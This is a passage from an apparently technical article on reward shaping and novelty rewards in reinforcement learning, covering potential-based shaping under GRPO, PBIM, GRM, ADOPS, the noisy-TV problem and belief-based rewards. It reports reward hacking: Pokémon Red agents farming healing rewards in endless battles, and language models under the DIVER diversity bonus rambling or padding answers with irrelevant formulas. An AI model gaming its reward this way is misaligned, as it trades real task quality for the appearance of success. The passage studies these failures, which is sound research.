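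Medical systems that question patients are a natural place for an evidence potential. REFUEL, a symptom checker that Peng and colleagues described in 2018, used reward shaping to steer its questions towards symptoms that the patient had. Most patients have only a few of the many symptoms a system could ask about, so an untrained agent mostly hears "no". A potential for such a system could count the confirmed symptoms, $n(s)$, with a weight $\lambda$:

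$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} \lambda\, n(s) & \text{while the questions continue} \\ 0 & \text{once the system names a disease} \end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and no discounting, each "yes" adds 0.1 to the reward and each "no" adds nothing. The system could collect several of these rewards by asking about common complaints such as tiredness, but it loses them all when it names a disease, so it ends with a net gain only if the diagnosis is correct.

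### Paying for reduced uncertainty

Designers can also apply the theorem to an agent's beliefs by making the potential a function of the belief $b$. The shaping reward for moving to a new belief $b'$ is then $\gamma\Phi(b') - \Phi(b)$. Forbes and colleagues credit this extension to Eck and colleagues (2016).

A natural choice is to make the potential higher when the agent is less uncertain. *Entropy*, written $H(b)$, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. If $\Phi(b) = -H(b)$ and $\gamma = 1$, the shaping reward for each observation is the drop in entropy, and the sum over a rollout is:

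$$H(b_0) - H(b_T)$$

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make the same observation about rewards for learning how an environment works.

In the tiger problem, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which door hides the tiger. Hearing a growl from the left reduces this to about 0.61 bits and earns the agent a shaping reward of 0.39. A second growl from the left reduces it to about 0.20 bits and earns another 0.41. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the agent's uncertainty returns to 1 bit and it loses the 0.39, so it can't gain extra reward by becoming uncertain and then regaining certainty.

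The agent can gain reward just by becoming more certain, though, if the final potential isn't reset. The earlier page, which moved an agent's confidence in Lyon from 70% to either 90% or 60% without changing its answer, removes about 0.078 bits of uncertainty on average. If the agent gets a reward of 1 per bit and a penalty of 0.04 per search, reading the page yields about 0.038 more than answering straight away, so the best policy now includes a pointless search.

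Resetting the potential to zero fixes this by rewarding the agent at the last step for whatever uncertainty it still has. An agent that answers at once receives 0.88, its full starting uncertainty. An agent that reads the page first receives, on average, 0.078 for reading and 0.80 for answering. Both get the same total, so the agent that reads the page gains nothing to offset the 0.04 it loses by reading.

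### Why a correct potential does nothing in basic GRPO

Suppose that GRPO uses a single reward for each rollout, and rollout $i$ earns a task reward of $R_i$. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, its shaped reward is:

$$R_i' = R_i + 0 - \Phi(s_0) = R_i - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every rollout in the group starts from the same question, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all of them. GRPO then subtracts the group average, $\bar{R} - \Phi(s_0)$, and the constant disappears:

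$$\big(R_i - \Phi(s_0)\big) - \big(\bar{R} - \Phi(s_0)\big) = R_i - \bar{R}$$

Adding a constant doesn't change the standard deviation either, so the model gets exactly the same update as it would without shaping. The potential therefore can't speed up or slow down learning.

For the four rollouts in the table above, the advantages with the last step in place are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for the task reward alone. Without the last step, they are about +1.25, +0.67, −0.67 and −1.25. The evidence reward then has an effect, but only because it scores a correct answer with three documents higher than an equally correct answer with none.

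When every rollout in a group fails, a correct potential gives them all the same score, so the advantages are still zero. In this kind of training, an evidence reward that changes the update isn't a correct potential, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

The cancellation also depends on using the same $\gamma$ throughout. If the designer computes the shaping rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$ but the training software adds them up without discounting, the total includes a small time penalty, equal to 1% of the potential for every turn on which the agent holds its evidence. The penalty is therefore largest for the agents with the most evidence. An agent with a potential of 0.3 that continues for five more turns loses 0.015.

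A correct potential can still help if the training method gives separate credit to each step. Suppose the potential estimates the chance of a correct answer, and it starts at 0.2. A search finds the key document and raises the estimate to 0.8. The agent then misreads the document and answers wrongly. The search earns +0.6 and the answer earns −0.8. The total is −0.2, the same as for any other wrong answer to that question.

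If the training method credits each action with all the rewards from that point on, the search gets −0.2 and the answer, where the misreading happened, gets −0.8. If the answer had been correct, the search would have got +0.8 and the answer +0.2. Each action's credit is the final task reward minus the potential just before the action. Subtracting the potential doesn't favour one action over another in the same state, so the guarantee still holds, and a good estimate makes the credit less noisy.

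A more short-sighted method, which credits each action only with its own reward, loses the guarantee because it ignores the later deductions, although the +0.6 it gives the search seems fairer. With a potential of 0.1 per document, it would encourage the agent to collect documents and discourage it from answering whenever it was likely to be wrong. This method is safe only if the potential is very accurate. Müller and Kudenko note that if the potential equals the true value of each state under the best policy, the shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every other action.

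### Novelty rewards

Many exploring agents receive an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The original theorem doesn't cover these rewards, because the novelty of a state depends on where the agent has already been. Researchers have therefore tried to convert arbitrary rewards into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method that learned a potential from any reward a designer supplied, with a proof that it left the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. Summing the shaping rewards leaves over a term that depends on the potential, and because the learned potential depended on the agent's action as well as its state, this term could favour one action over another. The proof treated the term as harmless because the potential started at zero, but the potential changes during training,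 and the term uses its current value. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but then even a helpful reward from the designer no longer sped up learning. They instead proposed PIES, a method that fades out the shaping reward over the course of training.

**PBIM.** Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect its novelty rewards as usual and take them all back on the last step. If $F_n$ is the novelty reward at step $n$ and the episode has $N$ steps, the reward on the last step is:

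$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is minus the total so far. With discounting, the final deduction has to scale up each earlier reward, because a deduction at the end counts for less than a reward of the same size at the start.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if every episode ends and the novelty reward at each step doesn't depend on later actions. Most novelty rewards meet the second condition. The main exception is *empowerment*, which rewards an agent for reaching states where its future actions have more influence.

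The deduction at the end can disrupt learning. Novelty rewards are usually positive, so the agent receives small gains throughout the episode and a large loss at the end, and it may learn to avoid whatever comes last, possibly including the goal. A *normalised* version of PBIM subtracts the average novelty reward from each novelty reward, which makes the expected deduction about zero.

**GRM.** Later in 2024, Forbes and colleagues extended PBIM to generalised reward matching (GRM), which lets the deduction come earlier. Each novelty reward must be deducted exactly once, never before the agent receives it, and the deduction must be increased to offset discounting. For instance, the designer can deduct each reward ten steps after the agent receives it. They proved that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies, under the same assumptions as PBIM.

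Both methods were tested in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The novelty reward was $\alpha$ divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode. In the hardest setting, $\alpha$ was 0.025 and $\gamma$ was 0.995. Delaying the goal by one step then lowers the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005, while waiting on a square the agent has already visited three times adds 0.025/4, or about 0.006. The plain novelty reward therefore gives the agent a reason to delay reaching the goal.

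| Novelty reward | Training steps before it reliably reached the goal | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 635 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Never | 635 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, deducted after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, deducted after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The two versions of PBIM have the same optimal policies in theory, but only the normalised version learned the task. It learned quickly, though it still took about 13 steps more than GRM. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a long delay hides the deduction from the agent, which keeps it exploring but can also leave it with bad habits. The results appear to come from a single training run for each setting, so I give little weight to the smaller differences.

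Long episodes expose a worse problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a deduction made 1,000 steps after a reward must be about 23,000 times as large to cancel it, so a novelty reward of 0.01 at the start leads to a deduction of around 230. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare points and episodes that can be very long, and the agent never scored.

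When a language model is trained with $\gamma = 1$, PBIM's deduction at the end of the episode is not scaled up to offset discounting. But its shaping rewards then add up to exactly zero in every rollout, so they again have no effect on GRPO when it uses only the total reward.

The same 2025 work proposed a different approach, ADOPS, in which the total novelty reward can depend on what the agent does. ADOPS estimates each action's value separately for the task reward and the novelty reward. It adjusts the novelty reward only when that reward would change which actions look better than the agent's current policy.

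Suppose the current policy is worth 0.7 in future task reward and 0.1 in future novelty reward, a total of 0.8. Another action is worth 0.6 in task reward and 0.3 in novelty reward, a total of 0.9. This action is worse for the task but has a higher total, so ADOPS cuts the action's novelty reward by slightly more than 0.1, which brings the total just below 0.8. If an action is at least as good for the task but has a lower total, ADOPS raises the action's novelty reward.

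The method works even when episodes don't end and when rewards depend on future actions. It assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. Because the estimates are usually poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tested a version called ADOPES, which introduces the corrections gradually.

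On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPES scored significantly higher than the plain novelty reward (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). This is fairly weak evidence, since it was one of three versions tested. The evidence against the older methods is stronger. GRM scored significantly lower than the plain novelty reward, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031). PIES did well at first, but its score dropped as the novelty reward faded towards zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. In this game the agent seems to need the novelty reward throughout training, so a method that leaves the best policy unchanged by removing that reward also takes away help the agent needs.

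### Information that outlasts the episode

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back all the shaping reward at the end of each episode. An agent that explores part of a maze in one episode can use what it learned in the next, so the information still has value. A search agent may have no use for the documents about Lyon when it answers the next question, but it can still use what it learned about phrasing queries.

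Another approach treats everything the agent has seen during training as part of the state, which makes the problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). The potential can then depend on the agent's entire history, and the shaping reward is still the discounted new potential minus the old one.

They proved two results. The first is about *meta-learning*, where training produces an agent that will have to learn in each new environment. A shaping reward is guaranteed to preserve the best way of learning if, and only if, it comes from a potential over histories. They tested this with a gambling problem in which one lever pays out 10% of the time, another pays out 90% of the time, and the agent has ten pulls to find out which is which. Without shaping, agents early in training switched levers too often. When the potential was the number of pulls on whichever lever paid out first,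 training found the best strategy sooner. When they rewarded those pulls directly, the agents stuck with that lever even if it was the bad one.

The second result covers ordinary training, provided the potential is bounded and never falls as training proceeds. It gives the weaker guarantee that the best policy for the shaped reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. The proof uses the same cancellation as before, which leaves the potential at the end of an episode as the only term the agent can influence within that episode. Because the potential is bounded and never falls, its increases must eventually become negligible, so the agent has almost nothing left to gain from them.

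In an experiment with 100 levers, one lever gave a reward of 10 and the rest gave nothing. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. The agent tried more levers than it did without shaping, and once it had tried them all, the extra reward settled to a constant. Averaged over 32 runs, it converged on pulling the right lever every time. When rewarded for varied behaviour instead, the agent kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

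Mountain Car, a standard test problem, was harder. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out, and it loses 1 for every step it takes, up to 200. Lidayan and colleagues tried three shaping rewards, with ten runs each:

- A direct reward for being far from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the goal, since reaching it would end the payments.
- Using the same distance as an ordinary potential was safe but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back.
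- Using the greatest distance so far in training as the potential helped the agent reach the goal sooner, and it didn't learn to avoid it.

A search agent could have a potential like this that counts how many different relevant documents it has found over all of training. This would encourage the agent to explore the collection early on. But the agent would get a reward for each document only once, so the reward would not encourage it to find a document again when a later question needs it.

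### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these results describe the best policy, which a training run may never find. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, which is the true value of each state. Whether the agent learned the route still depended on its initial estimates of each action's value. When the estimates started at −1 or 1, the agent hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to become consistent, and starting at 0.01 fixed that.

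The ideal potential gives a shaped reward of 0 for the best action and less for the others. If the agent's initial value estimates are all 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. If they are all −1, the first action it tries may turn out better than estimated even though it is not the best one, and the agent then keeps repeating it.

Discounting can also penalize progress. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 0.5, an action must raise the potential by more than about 0.005 to receive a positive shaping reward. A document that raises the estimated chance of a correct answer from 0.500 to 0.504 produces a shaping reward of −0.001. Later rewards make up for this, but an agent partway through training may not have learned that yet.

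Modern training software complicates matters further, for example by rescaling rewards during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews when the guarantees still hold under such complications. It lists as an open problem how the learner's stability relates to the speed at which a shaping reward changes.

Potential-based shaping cannot repair a bad task reward either. If a correct answer earns 1 whether the agent looked it up or guessed, a lucky guess and a researched answer are equally good both before and after shaping. If searching also carries a penalty, the lucky guess is better. A designer who wants answers based on evidence has to build that into the task reward, with the intention of changing the best policy.

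## Why can rewards for novelty lead agents away from useful evidence?

Until an agent finds its first task reward, it has only its intrinsic reward to follow. Designers reward novelty or surprise in the hope that the agent will learn about its surroundings and find useful evidence along the way. But they can't measure learning directly, so they use proxies that an agent can often increase without learning anything.

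### Four measurements that stand in for learning

A count-based bonus rewards an agent for going where it has rarely been. In *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments* (2020), a simulated robot at position $(x, y)$ receives:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n(x,y)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of visits to that position and $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. Plain counting fails when almost every observation is unique, as with camera images. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues therefore introduced *pseudo-counts*, which estimate a count from how much a model's probability for an observation changes after the model is trained on it once more.

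A prediction-error bonus rewards an agent for experiences that its own model of the world failed to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this version:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The model $f$ takes the current observation and the agent's action, and predicts $\phi(x_{t+1})$, a compressed description of the next observation. Its prediction error is a special case of *surprisal*, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, an event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

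*Empowerment* measures how much influence the agent has over what it will observe:

$$C = \max_{\nu}\, I(U; Y)$$

Here $U$ is a sequence of actions, $Y$ is the observation at the end of it, and $I(U;Y)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $U$ from seeing $Y$. Empowerment is the maximum of $I(U;Y)$ over all ways $\nu$ of choosing the actions at random. An agent with two buttons that each reliably turn on a different light has 1 bit of empowerment, and an agent with two buttons that do nothing has none.

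*Information gain* measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. If the agent gave each possible world $Q$ a probability $q(Q)$ before the observation and $p(Q)$ after it, the gain is:

$$\sum_Q p(Q) \log_2 \frac{p(Q)}{q(Q)}$$

Suppose an agent watches someone flip a coin that it knows is fair. It has nothing to learn, so its information gain is zero. But every flip has a surprisal of 1 bit, however long the agent watches. After each side has come up 5,000 times, a count-based bonus with $\lambda = 1$ is still about 0.014 for the next flip. And if the agent can choose which side of the coin faces up, it has 1 bit of empowerment.

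Designers often reward measurements that are easier to compute than information gain, even though information gain seems the obvious choice. To reward information gain, they have to specify the possible worlds and keep track of the agent's beliefs about them, which is easy for a coin but very hard for a robot with a camera.

### The noisy TV

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and soon ran into problems in environments with randomness. The standard example is a TV showing random pictures. A curious agent that finds the TV keeps watching because it can't predict the next picture.

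Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in practice. They had already trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, with surprisingly good results. One version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although the agents never received the points as a reward. They suggested that this worked because game designers lay out levels to keep showing players something new. Randomness hadn't caused visible trouble in these games, so they built an environment where they expected it to.

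The environment was a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With only this reward, it never found the goal in any trial. With an added prediction-error bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

Burda and colleagues then added a TV to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

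Suppose the TV has 16 channels and the remote control picks one at random. Even a perfect model can only give each channel a probability of 1/16, so every press has a surprisal of 4 bits. The rooms of the maze become predictable as the agent explores them, so their bonus fades. Burda and colleagues note that even without true randomness, a model too weak to predict something learnable has the same effect.

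One of the two tested versions had some protection against noise. Its description of each observation kept only the features that help identify which action the agent had just taken, which should filter out anything the agent doesn't control. But the agent controlled the TV with a remote, so the pictures could get through the filter.

Later methods try to stop rewarding the agent for noise:

- Random network distillation, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, drops the prediction of what comes next. A network learns to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network on the current observation, and the bonus is its error. Familiar pictures in a random order should therefore stop earning much, but fresh static can remain unfamiliar for a long time. It was the first method to beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations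 or access to the game's internal state.
- Another method trains several models and rewards the agent when they disagree. With enough data, they should all predict the same average picture for the TV, and the bonus disappears.
- A third subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise from the prediction error.
- *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) describes a method that trains descriptions of neighbouring frames to be similar, so the TV's random pictures blur into an average that is easy to predict.

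Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, object that many such methods need either strong assumptions or a lot of data before they can recognise noise, so noise dominates the early exploration. They reward improvement in the model instead, an idea that also goes back to 1991:

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}] - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the model's squared error, measured before and after its latest update. If the squared error in a new corridor falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the agent earns $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the squared error on the TV stays at 0.8, the agent earns nothing. A separate network estimates the old model's expected error, because comparing the old and new models on a single observation can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

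Hou and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. In their experiments, the agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents using earlier methods. But they describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

### An alarm that may never ring

Some of the agents in the maze eventually got past the TV, so better training might solve the problem. To test this, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, assumed perfect training. They worked out which policies maximise each reward exactly and asked how much evidence those policies collect.

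Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes:

- **Inspection** shows whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- **Play** keeps the display on but doesn't show whether the alarm will ring. The display shows a digit, which the agent controls with two buttons, and a random colour.

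In both modes, turns alternate between updating the display and showing whether the alarm is ringing. The agent knows from the start how the display works, so it can learn only about the alarm.

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether an agent could use the record of one to write a convincing record of another. By this test, inspection is strictly more informative than play. An agent that inspected could write a convincing record of play by copying its alarm observations and flipping coins for the colours. An agent that played would have to guess what inspection would have shown, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might ring later or never. Any rule for guessing is wrong at least half the time in some possible world.

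For rewards that depend on beliefs, the agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the alarm never rings, a 25% chance that it rings at the first opportunity, a 12.5% chance that it rings at the second, and so on. The first two rows below come from applying the paper's formulas to particular cases.

| Reward | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, total over 100 observations | At most 20.4 | Typically about 30, pressing one button throughout |
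| Surprise, first alarm turn | 0.5 bits on average | 0.81 bits on average |
| Surprise, first action | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Surprise, each later display turn | 0 | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, each later display turn | 0 | 1 bit |

The count bonus for an observation is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is how often the agent has already seen it. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, so the bonus shrinks quickly. An agent that plays instead spreads its observations over more labels, so its bonus shrinks more slowly. Viteri and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this bonus over 64 or more observations skips inspection.

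With surprisal as the reward, the first action earns the same whether the agent inspects or plays. Inspection shows the answer and a random colour, play shows a random digit and a random colour, and all four combinations are equally likely in both cases, so the reward doesn't distinguish the answer from the random digit. From then on, the playing agent earns one bit for every random colour. It also earns more from the alarm than the inspecting agent does, because it can't predict whether the alarm will sound. All the best policies skip inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so making the agent more patient doesn't help.

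Empowerment is higher during play because the agent can choose the digit on the display, whereas after inspection the buttons do nothing. An agent that maximises its average empowerment, or its discounted total, therefore keeps controlling a digit from which it learns nothing and forgoes inspection, the only way to learn the answer immediately.

A reward for information gain favours inspecting over playing if later rewards count for less or the number of turns is limited. Without either condition, both earn 2 bits in total, because an agent that watches the alarm forever becomes almost certain of the answer. In that case, some of the best policies never inspect.

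The comparison is strict, and skipping inspection can matter less than it suggests. After ten turns in which the alarm stays silent, the playing agent gives only about a 0.1% chance that the alarm will ever ring, so it has lost little if it can wait. But if someone needs the answer after the first action, the agent can only guess and will be right half the time.

### Three facts that earn more than four

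Rewarding changes in belief doesn't always solve the problem, because the size of a change can be measured in several ways. Viteri and colleagues compared information gain with three alternatives. *Brier* sums the squared changes in probability, *Absolute* sums their sizes, and *Hellinger* sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities:

$$r_{\text{Abs}} = \sum_Q |p(Q) - q(Q)| \qquad r_{\text{Hel}} = \sum_Q \big(\sqrt{p(Q)} - \sqrt{q(Q)}\big)^2$$

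With discounting, all four favour inspection in the alarm example. They disagree in a second example, where the unknown is a string of four bits and all 16 strings are equally likely. The agent's first action can reveal all four bits at once. Alternatively, it can reveal the first three bits one at a time, in which case the agent never learns the fourth. Without discounting, the expected rewards are:

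| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

The Absolute reward, which adds up the changes in each string's probability, can be higher when an agent learns less but does so in smaller steps. If the agent learns all four bits at once, the true string's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other 15 probabilities fall from 1/16 to 0, which adds another 15/16 and brings the reward to 1.875. No single update can give a reward above 2. If the agent learns only the first bit, eight probabilities double and eight fall to zero, for a reward of 1. The second and third bits also give 1 each, so learning three bits one at a time gives a total of 3. Both Absolute and Hellinger favour learning three bits this way over learning all four at once, at any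 discount factor from 0.9 to 1.

Expected information gain can't grow this way. Without discounting, it adds up to the total drop in expected uncertainty, however the beliefs change along the way, like the entropy rewards in the previous section. The Brier reward does the same with a different measure of uncertainty. The absolute and Hellinger rewards add up the size of each change in beliefs, so a sequence with more total change can earn more even if the final beliefs are worse.

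### When belief rewards are reliable

Viteri and colleagues proved that rewards like information gain and Brier favour more informative policies under certain conditions. The agent's reward is the expected increase, without discounting, in a continuous and *strictly convex* score $\Psi$ for its beliefs. Strictly convex means that the score of an average of two different beliefs is always lower than the average of their scores. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, a strictly more informative policy always earns strictly more. If some policy can reproduce the evidence of every other policy, only such policies maximise the reward.

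If there are finitely many worlds, none is too unlikely to affect the average error. For example, if the least likely world has a probability of 0.01, an average error of 0.0001 means the error in any world is at most 0.01. But the alarm has infinitely many possible delays, with probabilities that shrink towards zero, so an agent can be badly wrong about very late alarms with almost no effect on its average error.

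Even a good reward can't make every fact available. In another of their examples, the first action can reveal either of two bits but not both, so the designer has to decide which bit matters more.

They also constructed a score that rewards every strict improvement in evidence, even with infinitely many worlds, but proved that no general algorithm can compute it. In a small test on 22 sets of worlds, a simplified version led to more informative policies than the Brier score in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. Their earlier benchmark had shown no wins over the Brier score, so they don't claim a general advantage.

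All of these results concern exact optimisation in small synthetic environments. An agent in training might inspect the machine by accident and learn from it, or might never find the policy that maximises its reward. The examples do rule out insufficient training as an explanation for the noisy TV, because more training alone can't fix a reward whose best policies avoid the evidence.

### What exploring robots should look for

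Designers of exploring robots have tried to get around the problem by choosing more concrete measurements. Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020), in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, compared four kinds of reward for simulated robots in 3D scans of real buildings:

- *Curiosity* rewards visits to places where the robot's predictions are uncertain.
- *Novelty* rewards visits to places where the robot hasn't been.
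- *Coverage* rewards viewpoints that reveal areas the robot hasn't seen.
- *Reconstruction* rewards views that help the robot predict parts of the building it hasn't seen.

A robot standing in a doorway may see the whole room, so walking to each corner would earn more novelty reward but little more coverage. Coverage based on floor area also protects against the noisy TV, since changing the channel reveals no new floor. But a robot could map every room without looking inside a cupboard, which would be a problem if someone then asked it to fetch a cup. The designer therefore has to know in advance what kind of information will be useful.

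Agents given a curiosity reward based on prediction error have done poorly on more concrete measures, such as how much area they cover or how many usable objects they discover. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), one such agent explored a 3D maze with no task reward. The area it covered rose at first, then fell as training continued and the agent spent more and more of its time firing its weapon. *Learning Affordance Landscapes* used curiosity as a baseline for a robot that had to discover which objects it could interact with. Training the curious robot for five times as long made it no better at this.

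An *impact* reward, given for large changes in what the robot sees, has a similar weakness. *Embodied Agents for Efficient Exploration and Smart Scene Description* (2023) warns that a robot could repeat a cycle of high-impact movements while exploring very little. For instance, it could turn back and forth between a bright window and a dark wall.

### Healing for reward in Pokémon Red

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, give a detailed account of how a trained agent responds to several shaping rewards at once. Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game in which the player explores a large world and trains creatures to fight. The agent pressed one button at a time and had to get through roughly the first fifth of the game. It could earn four rewards:

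- 2 for each event, such as winning an important battle or advancing the story
- 0.005 for each new position it visited in an episode
- up to 2.5 for restoring one creature's health, in proportion to the health regained
- 0.5 for each level its creatures gained, falling to an eighth of a point once their levels added up to 22

Each version of the agent trained five times. Brock is the first major opponent, and Cerulean City comes later, beyond a cave called Mt. Moon. The three possible starting creatures are Squirtle, Bulbasaur and Charmander.

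| Agent | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode | Positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, standard rewards | 99% | 85% | 13 | 4,275 |
| Squirtle, no reward for new positions | 0% | 0% | 0 | 35 |
| Squirtle, ten times the reward for new positions | 4% | 0% | 0 | 3,284 |
| Bulbasaur, standard rewards | 95% | 0% | 399 | 2,283 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 9 | 4,787 |
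| Charmander, standard rewards | 69% | 53% | 26 | 2,871 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 94% | 88% | 3 | 5,399 |

The Bulbasaur agent found a way to collect the healing reward repeatedly. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, and so do Zubat, the bats that fill Mt. Moon. The two drained each other in nearly endless battles, and the agent earned a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered health. When Bulbasaur was about to faint, the agent took it to a healing centre for another reward. In some runs with other setups, the agent fought wild creatures near its home town and returned to its character's mother to heal.

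These agents exploited the same flaw in their reward as the bicycle agent that rode in a loop. They earned reward when their creatures regained health but lost none when the creatures took damage. Restoring one creature from near zero health earned more reward than winning an important battle.

However, removing the healing reward slightly reduced the Squirtle agent's average number of completed milestones, from 4.19 to 3.94 out of 7. The agent stopped visiting healing centres, which are also where it restarts after a defeat, so it had to walk further each time it lost.

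The reward for new positions was necessary too, since without it the agent barely left the starting area. Multiplying it by ten made 40 new positions, instead of 400, worth as much as an event. The agent then avoided battles and menus to save time for walking. But it visited fewer positions than the standard agent, probably because avoiding battles made it complete fewer events, which extend the episode and open up new parts of the map.

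When the agent could choose its first creature, discounting also led it to consistently pick Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander was one or two button presses closer, so the reward for choosing arrived sooner. Beating Brock took over 3,000 steps on average, and with $\gamma = 0.997$ a reward that far away keeps only about 0.01% of its value.

Results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but the 399 heals are a large difference. Later work on the same game suggests that the problem persists. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents often get stuck repeating actions, using menus pointlessly or wandering aimlessly, and they added several mechanisms to prevent this.

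### A diversity bonus for language models

Language models can also exploit novelty rewards. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a method called DIVER. It uses GRPO with eight answers per problem and adds a bonus to answers that differ from the other seven. The bonus is meant to stop the model from trying the same approach every time.

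They measured the difference in two ways. *Textual diversity* compares the wording of an answer with the others in its group, using BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences. *Equational diversity* is the share of formulas in the answer that appear in none of the others. If $d(o)$ is the diversity of answer $o$, the total reward is:

$$R'(o) = R(o) + \lambda\, d(o)$$

A model can produce a different answer much more easily than a correct one, especially on hard problems. If all eight answers are wrong, even a small diversity bonus determines which of them the model learns to imitate, as the evidence reward did in the earlier GRPO example.

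DIVER's two main safeguards are capping the diversity bonus and giving it only to correct answers. DIVER also reduces $\lambda$ as training proceeds.

Hu and colleagues compared four rules for deciding which answers get the bonus. When all answers or only wrong answers received it, test accuracy fell sharply and the answers became extremely long, because rambling was an easy way to be different. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Only restricting the bonus to correct answers avoided the problem. The comparison supports that restriction but doesn't show how much the clipping contributes.

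If only correct answers can get the bonus, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, although trying something new would help most on such problems. The bonus can also still favor a less accurate model, though capping it limits how much accuracy the model can lose and still earn more reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is capped at 0.1. A model that is always right but never original averages 1 per problem, while one that gets the full bonus whenever it is right averages more as long as its accuracy is above about 91%.

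Hu and colleagues' bonus makes an original correct answer earn more than an ordinary one. They say the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged because they derive it from a potential, but that guarantee requires resetting the potential to zero at the end of an episode, which they don't do.

DIVER still improved results, with its best version averaging 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a GRPO baseline without the bonus. In principle, a model could pad a correct solution with irrelevant formulas to raise its equational diversity. If one of a solution's four formulas is unique, it scores 0.25. Adding four irrelevant formulas that no other answer contains raises the score to 0.625. Hu and colleagues found no sign that such padding lowered quality overall. A separate language model ranked answers on qualities including logic, relevance and efficiency, and placed DIVER's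 first 76.4% of the time.

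## How are search agents rewarded for finding relevant evidence?

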